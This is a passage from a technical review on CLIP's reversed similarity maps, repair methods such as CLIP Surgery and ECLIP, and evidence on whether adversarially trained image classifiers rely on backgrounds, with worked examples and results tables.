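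The other score in these papers is mIoU, the intersection over union (IoU) averaged over pictures and classes. In 2022 Li and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each picture. A threshold low enough to include every patch gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture, so even a completely reversed map gets that score. This probably explains why all five versions of CLIP scored between 17.3% and 18.0% on VOC 2012.

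### Pooling as the cause

The 2022 explanation concerns pooling, the step that combines the features of many patches into one vector. Li and colleagues first ruled out poor features as the cause by replacing CLIP's image encoder with DINO, whose attention follows objects much more closely. The similarity map still had higher values on the background. They then froze CLIP and trained new final projections with three kinds of pooling. The mSC was −13.9% with attention pooling, −4.1% with averaging and 16.7% with max pooling, which takes the highest value in each channel.

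They attribute the difference to a "semantic shift" between object and background. For each channel, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value and checked whether that patch lay in the same region under attention pooling as under max pooling. On average, about 194 of 512 channels switched between object and background.

However, the patch closest to an average need not be the one that contributed most to it. Suppose a channel has the value 10 on one sheep patch and 2 on each of three grass patches. The average is 4, so the grass patches are closest, although the sheep patch supplied 10 of the 16 points in the sum. The channel would count as shifted even though no feature had moved. Max pooling may correct the map for a simpler reason. During training, it makes individual patches match the text, whereas averaging only requires the combined vector to match.

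The researchers turned max pooling into a method called ECLIP, which trains the new projections on three million image-text pairs and uses DINO's attention to locate the objects. For a transformer with 16 by 16 patches, the mSC on VOC 2012 rose from −18.6% to 26.2%. Recognition did not change, because the classifier still used the old projections. ECLIP's map therefore comes from an added part of the network that plays no role in the classification.

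### CLIP Surgery

In 2023 Li and colleagues put the blame on the attention layers instead. The model learns queries, keys and values separately, and nothing in CLIP's training requires a sheep patch to attend to other sheep patches. CLIP Surgery replaces queries and keys with values:

$$A_{\text{raw}}=\sigma(s\,QK^\top)V,\qquad A_{\text{new}}=\sigma(s\,VV^\top)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, s is a scaling constant, and σ turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose a sheep patch has the query (1, 0), the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 0), while a grass patch has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1). With s = 2, the sheep patch's output under ordinary attention is 12% its own value and 88% the grass patch's, so it looks like grass. Value-value attention reverses these weights, so the output looks like sheep.

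To show that the new attention follows objects, they used the average foreground share defined earlier, which they call mFSR. They computed it from the last layer's attention weights for the patch that best matches the text. Most pictures had a high share with value-value attention, and few did with ordinary attention. But in ordinary CLIP the best-matching patch often lies on the background, and a background patch that attends to similar patches will have a low share. Some of the gain may therefore come from measuring attention from a different patch.

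The next change skips the feed-forward layers, or MLPs. Li and colleagues compared the output of each layer for the CLS token with the descriptions of the correct classes. The last MLP's output had a cosine of only 0.12 with them, well below the usual cosine between a picture and a wrong class. They therefore added a second path, which starts at block 7 and adds up only the outputs of the new attention:

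$$\hat x_{i+1}=A_{\text{new}}(x_i)+\hat x_i,\qquad \hat x_7=x_7$$

The original path runs beside it unchanged and still produces the classification. The map comes from the second path.

Finally, they remove what the classes have in common. The map of ordinary CLIP for an empty text looks much like its map for a real class, so much of the brightness has nothing to do with the class. With $f_i$ for the embedding of patch i and $t_k$ for the text embedding of class k, the corrected score is

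$$S_{ik}=f_i\cdot t_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\,(f_i\cdot t_j)$$

where the weights $w_j$ are larger for classes that match the whole picture well. Suppose a grass patch scores 0.26 for each of "sheep", "dog" and "car", while a sheep patch scores 0.24 for "sheep" and 0.15 for the others. The raw "sheep" map is brighter on the grass. With equal weights, subtracting the averages leaves 0 for the grass and 0.06 for the sheep, so the map now favours the object.

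Averaged over the five versions of CLIP, the whole method raised mIoU by between 22.11 percentage points on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 35.95 on VOC 2012. The mSC rose by between 47.72 and 65.21 points, depending on the dataset. The researchers also tested the components on PASCAL Context, another set of annotated photographs:

| Change to the computation | mSC |
|---|---|
| None | −16.7% |
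| New attention in the last layer only | 29.1% |
| New attention in several layers, one path | −7.7% |
| Second path with MLPs only | −4.3% |
| Second path with new attention only | 34.3% |

The last row is the full method, which includes the subtraction, so the other changed rows probably include it too. Changing only one layer achieved most of the repair. Without the subtraction, the new attention and the second path gave 31.2%. The researchers did not report a result for the subtraction alone, although it could reverse some maps by itself, as the example shows.

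### Turning the map upside down

A much simpler repair needs no change to the network. Reversed CLIP (RCLIP), also from the 2022 paper, takes the ordinary similarity map and computes

$$M_r=1-M$$

Inverting the map automatically flips the sign of the mSC, so the change from −18.6% to 18.6% on VOC 2012 adds no evidence. The rise in mIoU from 17.5% to 36.3% is more informative, because inverting a random map would not help to outline objects. CLIP's final patches distinguish objects from backgrounds, but with the opposite sign to what people expect. Comp-TGA's inverted map differs because it starts from a sentence that denies the class.

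Inversion also works in an application. *AnchorPrune* (2026) describes a method for discarding most of the patches that a chatbot receives from CLIP. Choosing patches by inverted similarity gave better results than choosing them by ordinary similarity on all three benchmarks, at both settings tested. The largest relative gain was from 74.2 to 85.3. The paper does not claim, however, that CLIP's similarity is always inverted.

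An inverted map can outline objects well without marking the evidence for the predicted class. If the background is bright in the original map for every text, including an empty one, the inverted map will highlight any object that stands out. In a picture of a sheep and a dog, it could highlight both for the word "sheep".

### Whether the repaired map explains the original model

CLIP Surgery separates objects from backgrounds using CLIP's own parameters and no training, so the information needed to do this must already have been in the model. This is strong evidence against the claim that maps highlighting the background show a failure to represent the object. It is weaker evidence of what the classifier uses, because a model can hold information that never affects its answer.

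Zhao and colleagues object that changing the architecture makes the explanation harder to interpret. The classifier never computes value-value attention, and CLIP's score does not depend on the final patch tokens, repaired or not. It is also risky to choose a repair by how well its map matches the object's location. If CLIP relied on grass to recognise a sheep, a map that showed this correctly would score badly, and the researchers would prefer one that wrongly highlighted the sheep.

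Deletion tests give some support to this objection. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) removed the brightest pixels in each map first and measured CLIP's average accuracy over the test, where lower is better. Accuracy was 31% with CLIP Surgery's maps, 25% with Grad-ECLIP's and 18% with the paper's own method. That method blocks attention to one group of similar patches at a time in the original network and measures how much the match with the text falls. In the paper's examples, the resulting maps mostly cover the object.

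More direct evidence comes from Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, who measured what each patch adds to the CLS token in unmodified CLIP. In one layer, the contribution of patch i is

$$C_i=W_{\text{proj}}\sum_h a_i^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

where $a_i^h$ is the CLS token's attention to the patch in head h. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ turns the patch's token into what the head delivers, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ converts the result into an embedding that researchers can compare with text. Unlike a raw attention map, this accounts for both the weight and the content.

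The researchers used COCO photographs to compare these contributions with other quantities from the last block of a transformer-based CLIP. They checked whether the patch that best matched the object's name lay inside the object's box, and subtracted the average match outside the box from the average match inside.

| Quantity | Best patch inside the box | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 21.8% | 0.000 |
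| Attention output | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| Attention output plus residual | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Final patch tokens | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Contributions to the CLS token | 65.7% | 0.275 |

The final patch tokens give a reversed map, but the contributions to the CLS token point strongly to the object. In a larger version of CLIP, the best patch lay inside the object's box 14.0% of the time when using the final tokens and 68.9% when using the contributions. This is the best evidence that ordinary CLIP's map is misleading, because Liu and colleagues took both quantities from the same unmodified computation. However, the evidence covers only the direct contributions in single layers, and a token at the sheep's position may by then contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

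The table also casts doubt on the 2023 diagnosis. Ordinary query-key attention produces an output that already favours the object, and the reversal returns when the residual connection adds the patch's earlier content. The last MLP isn't the main cause either. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output at every patch with the average over all patches, the map stayed reversed. CLIP Surgery may work partly because its second path adds up several attention outputs, which reduces the influence of the earlier content. If so, the repair is useful but its original explanation is incomplete.

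### Reversed maps in accurate models

Other recent work confirms that the pattern is common in CLIP but explains it differently. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) ranks the 576 patches of each picture by similarity to a description of one object. The patches on that object rank near the bottom. The paper attributes this to CLIP's contrastive training, which teaches the model to match each picture with its own text and not with others.

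Schaffer and colleagues tested 26 models trained on pictures and text. Depending on the model, the object scored above the background in only 1.5% to 22.5% of pictures. One was a SigLIP model, whose loss function treats each picture-text pair separately, so the reversal doesn't require CLIP's particular loss function. It doesn't require training on text either. For two ordinary classifiers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low under small changes to the model's parameters, the figures were 6.4% and 14.4%.

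Their toy transformer, mentioned earlier, shows how a reversed map can accompany a correct answer. In simplified form, attention gives every token the total evidence from all patches, and the residual connection lets a patch token keep its own evidence as well. Depending on the weights, a patch's own evidence counts either with the total or against it. Suppose a sheep patch supplies 8 points and two grass patches supply 1 each:

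| | CLS token | Sheep patch | Each grass patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence added | 10 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Own evidence subtracted | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The classifier uses only the CLS token, so its prediction is the same in both cases. In this toy model, as in the measurements of CLIP's last block, the residual connection produces the reversal. This similarity suggests that CLIP may also subtract a patch's own evidence in this way, but nobody has shown that it does.

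Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images of a patterned square placed somewhere in random noise. The noise was independent of the class, so the background itself contained no evidence about it. Some models still produced reversed maps, and the same task could lead to either kind of map depending on the random seed. A reversed map is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on context. The experiment does not show whether attention had copied information about the square into the noise patches, as the lazy aggregation hypothesis of Shi and colleagues would suggest.

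### Maps detached from predictions on purpose

Researchers can also deliberately manipulate a network's map while keeping its predictions correct. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained convolutional networks to classify images correctly while producing Grad-CAM maps that highlight the borders of the picture. They built on Heo and colleagues (2019), who had manipulated maps similarly.

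The main test was to distinguish photographs of real, healthy irises from six other kinds of image, such as printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks with the false border maps were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for networks trained to match maps drawn by people. The researchers also fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to produce false maps, but the main text gives no accuracy figures for them, so the evidence that accuracy is maintained comes from the iris task.

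Part of the explanation is that Grad-CAM follows the score of one class, while the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same quantity u to every class score changes nothing in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(y_1+u,\dots,y_K+u)=\mathrm{softmax}(y_1,\dots,y_K)$$

If u, the term that all class scores share, depends on the border of the picture, it can still change the Grad-CAM map. To cancel u, Piland and colleagues subtract the average score of the other classes before they compute the gradient. CLIP Surgery similarly subtracts what all classes share.

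After the deceptive fine-tuning, the new maps changed less than the Grad-CAM maps in three of the four ImageNet networks. In a ResNet, the mean squared change was 0.057, compared with 0.232 for Grad-CAM. In the fourth network, ConvNeXt, the new maps changed slightly more, 0.115 compared with 0.111. Shared scores therefore do not account for every way of detaching a map.

These networks were explicitly trained to produce a false map, whereas ordinary adversarial training has no such objective. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately even when its map is misplaced, but not how often this happens without that objective.

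### Applying the argument to robust CLIP

The diagnosis of ordinary CLIP does not directly apply to FARE's attention to blank areas, because FARE's map shows attention weights in the first layer, while opposite visualisation mainly concerns final patch tokens. FARE's map can be misleading for a different reason. As explained earlier, the first layer's attention step adds almost the same output to every picture.

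The closest evidence for the last layer of robust CLIP comes from the Grad-ECLIP maps that Gong and colleagues made after adversarial fine-tuning. Grad-ECLIP also combines a measure of attention with the values that patches send to the CLS token. The brightest point in these maps usually fell on the object. Calculating the contributions layer by layer in FARE and TeCoA as well would show whether their CLS tokens collect evidence from the object while their similarity maps highlight the background.

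## The case that background attention reveals reliance on context

A map that highlights the grass may also be accurate, because the model may use the grass as evidence for "sheep". Grass is then a spurious feature, one that correlates with the class in the training pictures without defining it. The wool and the muzzle are core features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features than ordinary training does. Their evidence is a theorem about linear models and tests of twenty robust networks. They tested reliance on context directly, by measuring how predictions change with the background, but they did not study attention maps, so their results are only indirect evidence about what it means when a map highlights the background.

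### Spreading the attacker's budget

Most of the attacks described so far use an ℓ∞ (l-infinity) budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

Using the background can help a model resist an ℓ2 attack, but not an ℓ∞ attack. A 224 by 224 picture has about 150,000 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5 can change every value by about 3.3 steps out of 255. If the model uses only a sheep that fills a quarter of the picture, the attacker can concentrate the whole budget there and change each value by 6.6 steps. If the model also uses the grass, the attacker has to leave the grass alone or weaken the attack on the sheep. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacker can change every value by 4 steps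 at once, so attacking the grass doesn't weaken the attack on the sheep.

Moayeri and colleagues made this precise for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features. The features X follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the true relation is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

where W is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature. Spurious features correlate with the core ones but add nothing once the core ones are known.

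An attacker adds a change δ to the features, with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$. The worst such change increases the size of the model's error by $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The loss under attack is therefore

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2\Big]$$

Without an attack, the error has variance $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian error is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Multiplying out the square and rearranging gives Theorem 1:

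$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad c_2=1-c_1^2$$

This loss does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. It is lower when the error and the weights are smaller, with the size of the weights measured by the ordinary length of θ for an ℓ2 attack and by the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. The true weights give the smallest error, but other weights may give a lower loss under attack.

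### An example with two features

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 between them, true weights of (1, 0) and no noise. Under an ℓ2 attack, the loss rises both with the error and with the length of θ. The best weights must therefore have the smallest possible error for their length, and ridge regression finds exactly such weights. It adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the squared error, and its solution is

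$$\theta=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^{\text{opt}}=\frac{1}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.64}\begin{pmatrix}0.36+\lambda\\ 0.8\lambda\end{pmatrix}$$

With λ = 0 this gives the true weights. With λ = 1 it gives about (0.405, 0.238), so the spurious feature accounts for 26% of the squared length. As λ increases further, that share approaches 39%.

A ridge strength of 1 corresponds to an attack budget of about 1.07. Against this attack, the best model that uses only the core feature has a loss of 0.95, while the model that also uses the spurious feature has a loss of 0.78. The spurious feature therefore makes the model more robust, even though it plays no part in the true relation. But the attack is large, because it can shift a feature by more than its standard deviation. With a budget of 0.61, the spurious share is only 3%.

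Under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty on the sum of absolute weights works like the lasso, a type of regression that sets unhelpful weights to exactly zero. A weight on the spurious feature adds as much to the penalty as an equal weight on the core feature but reduces the error less, so it stays at zero at every attack strength.

This changes if the spurious feature's values are multiplied by a factor greater than 1, because a smaller weight then has the same effect on the prediction and incurs a smaller penalty. In this example, the spurious weight becomes nonzero once the factor exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25. With a factor of 2, the model uses only the spurious feature at some attack strengths.

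In a photograph, the scale of a feature is roughly how much the pixel values must change to turn it into the feature of another class. Suppose that wool and goat hair differ by 0.05 in brightness at the finest level, while a meadow and the sea differ by 0.7 in one colour channel. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, or 0.016, can remove about a third of the difference in texture but only 2% of the difference in colour. Backgrounds may often have the larger scale, so a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks may still have a reason to use them.

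Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The spurious share rose with the budget under ℓ2 attacks and under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. It rose under ℓ∞ attacks only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they broke the correlation between the two kinds of feature, the models that used all five features deteriorated more than those restricted to the two core features.

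The theorem has limits, which they acknowledge. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, and it describes the ideal solution rather than the one training finds from a limited number of examples. It also concerns a linear model that predicts a number, which is very different from a deep network that classifies objects.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

To measure reliance on backgrounds in real classifiers, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of altered photographs called ImageNet-9. It has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. They cut the objects out of their original backgrounds and pasted them onto others. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class. The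 background gap is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{background gap}=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Same})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

Mixed-Same is a better baseline than the original photographs because both pasted versions have rough edges and small remnants of the old background. The gap between them therefore mainly reflects the effect of class information in the new background.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The same design trained only on pictures from the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Backgrounds contain usable information, since networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

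Xiao and colleagues also searched a large pool of backgrounds for any that made the network assign an object to the background's class. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. This is a worst-case figure, because one successful background per object is enough, but some backgrounds worked on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects.

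Of several methods tried, adversarial training did not reduce the gap, while training on pictures with random backgrounds removed it almost entirely. Adversarial training therefore did not make networks ignore the background, which one might have expected it to do if the background only gave attackers something to change.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison using two convolutional designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, from a public collection of networks trained on ImageNet against PGD attacks. Each design came in ten robust versions, five with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They used an ordinary version of each design as the baseline.

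On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger background gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatching test pictures. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models showed a larger drop in accuracy from matching to mismatching pictures than their baselines did. On both datasets, the drop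 tended to grow with the training budget.

The final layer was new, so the Waterbirds result partly reflects which features were easiest for it to use. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* shows that a network can rely on backgrounds even when its features contain enough information to recognise the object.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the same idea with real photographs from ObjectNet. The dataset shows household objects that workers photographed in their own homes, often against unusual backgrounds. Because robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, the researchers divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for the robust networks. For ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage without changing the setting, the ratio was about the same for all networks.

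The contrast suggests that robust networks suffer most when the setting changes. However, ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and rotation of each object. Agarwal and colleagues separated such factors for ordinary CLIP models, with synthetic pictures of the same object in many scenes. They used their masking-based maps to find which errors came mainly from the background. One large CLIP model gave these results:

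| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| New background and viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| New background and object size | 32.6% | 30.2% |

Changing the viewpoint halved the accuracy but hardly affected the share of errors caused by the background. Results on ObjectNet may therefore make context seem more important than it is. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds test its role more directly.

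### Noise on the object or the background

Another way to measure reliance is to damage one part of the picture and see how much accuracy falls. Moayeri and colleagues used two such scores from earlier research. RIVAL10 is a set of pictures in ten broad classes with outlines of the objects. For each network, the researchers add noise either to the object or to the background. With $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy under object noise, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy under background noise and $\bar a$ for their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

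$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so networks that tolerate noise to different degrees are easier to compare. For example, if accuracy is 50% with noise on the object and 70% with noise on the background, the average is 60% and the score is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

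Relative core sensitivity uses the same idea on Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core region of each picture. It can be computed on unmodified networks, whereas the RIVAL10 score requires a new final layer for the ten classes.

| Score | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground sensitivity (RIVAL10) | Falls as the budget grows | Falls as the budget grows |
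| Core sensitivity (Salient ImageNet-1M) | Falls as the budget grows | No such fall |

The results for ℓ2 training agree with the theorem. To explain the mixed result for ℓ∞ training, Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M. Many of its 1,000 classes share similar scenery, so a small change to a background may be enough to point the classifier to the wrong class. RIVAL10 has only ten very different classes, so the change would have to be larger. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure the scale of the background features in either dataset. The new final layer in the RIVAL10 test could also contribute to the difference.

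### Whether lower accuracy explains the result

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks generally depend more on backgrounds. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classified 56% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. Any network that gets worse at recognising objects might rely more on context, whether or not adversarial training was the cause.

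Their ordinary networks show this is possible. A small MobileNet with 68% accuracy on ImageNet scored 69.7% on Mixed-Same and had a gap of 13.6 points, a relative drop of 19.5%. This is slightly more than for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50. Accuracy is not the only factor, though, since an EfficientNet and a ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy had gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

Moayeri and colleagues paired ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training budgets that produce similar clean accuracy. For ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 56% after the strongest ℓ2 training and 55% after the strongest ℓ∞ training. The effect on backgrounds was still consistently stronger for ℓ2 training, so lower accuracy alone cannot explain it. There is much weaker evidence that ℓ∞ training has an effect separate from lower accuracy.

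Five more architectures, each tested in an ordinary version and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, showed the same pattern. So did ten robust versions of a wider ResNet-50, for which the strongest ℓ2 training increased the background gap by half. But some of the ℓ∞-trained versions had a smaller gap than the ordinary one. These versions were less accurate, so their accuracy may have had less room to fall, or ℓ∞ training may have reduced their reliance on backgrounds. The theorem does not explain why ℓ∞ training would do that.

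### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on context

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. They studied linear classifiers that distinguish two classes using a core feature and a spurious one. Two quantities describe the data. The bias ζ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the class. The separability of a feature measures how easily it distinguishes its two values:

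$$m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The two groups have averages μ and −μ, and Σ is the covariance within each group. When each data point is a single number, m is the squared ratio of μ to the standard deviation.

To keep the mathematics manageable, the analysis used a procedure in which a classifier was trained on clean data, the data were altered to attack it, and a second classifier was trained on the altered data. Both classifiers were tested on data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the class. When the bias was moderate, ℓ∞ attacks on the training data improved test accuracy. When the bias was strong, these attacks improved it only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks could reduce accuracy.

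A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose the core feature always points to the correct class with a strength of 1. The spurious feature has the same strength but points to the correct class in only 70% of examples, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every feature by 0.1 lowers the core feature's average from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 10%, and the spurious feature's from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of 25%. Training on the altered data therefore favours the core feature. If the spurious feature instead has a strength of 2 and points to the correct class in 95% of examples, its average falls from 1.8 to 1.7, a loss of about 6%, and training favours the spurious feature.

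An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it does the most damage to the features the classifier relies on most, often the core feature. This fits the finding that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds more consistently.

Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they generated new adversarial examples at every training step, as standard adversarial training does. However, all their experiments used linear models and artificial data with two features. They chose artificial data because the separability of a background is hard to measure in photographs. That difficulty also means nobody can yet use their theory to predict which robust image classifiers will rely on context.

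### Context as protection against attack

If context helps a model withstand attacks, stronger correlations with the background should increase accuracy under attack. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that most from five classes were redder and most from the other five were greener. They trained ordinary networks on the tinted pictures, then attacked those networks on test pictures with the same pattern of tints.

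The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attack. The improvement under attack was up to four times as large as on clean pictures. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, or 64 steps out of 255, so a small perturbation could hardly hide it.

They found a similar effect with real backgrounds. They fine-tuned robust networks on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand and tested each on the version it had trained on. Every network was more accurate with the informative backgrounds of Mixed-Same, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack. In these experiments, the background helped the networks resist attack.

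Context helps only if the model's response to grass differs from its response to water. The filtering explanation for FARE doesn't require such a difference, because a filter can work by attending to a region that adds the same output to every picture. The output of FARE's first attention module is nearly the same for every picture, so that module can't be an important source of context, though later layers could be.

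Adversarial training might produce this reliance the same way blur does in the earlier example of the sheep and the polar bear. Attacks make the objects in training pictures less reliable as evidence, so a robust model may learn to give context more weight and keep doing so on clean pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Whether the maps reveal the reliance

The difference between small and large changes may explain the conflict with Santos and colleagues, who found lower attribution on the background in robust convolutional networks. Most of their maps used gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to the image, not the effect of replacing the whole background.

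Suppose grass adds 2 points to the score for "sheep" and water adds none, and the score rises steadily with greenness over a range of 0.7. A perturbation of 0.016 can change the score by only about 0.05 points, but swapping the grass for water lowers it by 2. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to the perturbation but not to the swap. A gradient map could therefore become darker over the background while the model comes to rely more on the background.

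An attention map does not show what a bright patch contributes to the classifier's prediction. To support the claim that background attention reveals reliance on context, researchers need to show that the same classifier both attends to the background and depends on it.

Some experiments come close to showing that background attention reveals reliance on context. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures altered by PGD attacks and labelled with the incorrect class that the attack aimed for. The resulting models focused on the backgrounds and did worse on groups of pictures with misleading backgrounds, so their attention matched what they relied on. But standard adversarial training keeps the correct labels, so the result does not transfer to it directly.

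Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which ordinary CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but their map shows that the model relies on the surrounding water. Because their method blocks attention to patches, the map is itself a kind of dependence test. This is the clearest example of a background map that reflects real use of context. However, it is a single picture, and they report how often the background drives wrong answers but not how often it drives right ones.

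The background drove 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape. The CounterAnimals dataset divides animal photographs into easy and hard groups according to their backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background drove nearly the same share of errors in both groups, 6.2% and 7.3%. A drop in accuracy on unusual scenes therefore does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on context.

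### What context is worth

Using the background is not necessarily a fault in a model. Most photographs of sheep include grass, and people also use the setting to recognise objects that are blurred or partly hidden. Relying on context reduces accuracy only when the background no longer correlates with the class. Whether the grass is a shortcut or useful evidence therefore depends on where people will use the classifier.

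Xiao and colleagues tested how often a network needs the background to classify an ordinary picture correctly. For about 35% of the test pictures, one network was right with the original background but failed when the same object appeared on random ones. Only about 3% of the pictures had an original background that seemed to cause an error. These figures probably overstate the value of context, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove a useful clue.

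Their results for networks trained on different versions of ImageNet-9 allow a fairer estimate:

| Training pictures | Tested on same-class backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.8% | 53.6% | 86.0% |
| Objects pasted on same-class backgrounds | 74.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| Objects pasted on random backgrounds | 71.3% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

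Training on random backgrounds lowers accuracy on original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%, mostly because the network is trained on pasted pictures. A network trained on same-class backgrounds, which could still learn from context, reached only 75.0%, so giving up context accounts for about 2 points of the loss.

Of the two networks trained on pasted pictures, the one that learned to use context scored 3.1 points higher when the background matched the class and 20.2 points lower when the background was random. On these figures, using context raises overall accuracy only if fewer than about 13% of the pictures have random backgrounds. That may be true of holiday photographs of sheep, but perhaps not of pictures from a camera that must recognise animals on a motorway. This rough estimate comes from clear pictures in nine easy classes, and context may help more when objects are small or hard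 to see.

Results from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that CLIP uses context more when objects are small, since shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background. However, these are cases in which the background led CLIP to the wrong answer.

### CLIP and vision transformers

Recent tests show that ordinary CLIP can rely heavily on backgrounds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* reports that a transformer-based CLIP recognised only 34.6% of landbirds on water backgrounds in Waterbirds. The same study tested three sizes of CLIP on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with typical or changed surroundings. Accuracy was 80% to 84% with typical surroundings, 33% to 36% when the background was changed, and 68% to 75% when an accompanying object was changed instead.

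Yet CLIP may rely on spurious features less than some other classifiers. *From What to How* found that CLIP separated true members of a class from misleading images better than linear classifiers did, and that larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also tests CLIP on Waterbirds, using a version with a convolutional image encoder. None of these studies concerns models that resist adversarial perturbations.

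No one seems to have published a background-swap test on FARE, TeCoA or another adversarially trained vision transformer. Moayeri and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. The closest evidence for transformers comes from Croce and Hein, who found that the most damaging squares lay over features specific to the class, but they changed only one small square at a time. Changing one patch of grass might barely affect a model that uses a whole meadow as context.

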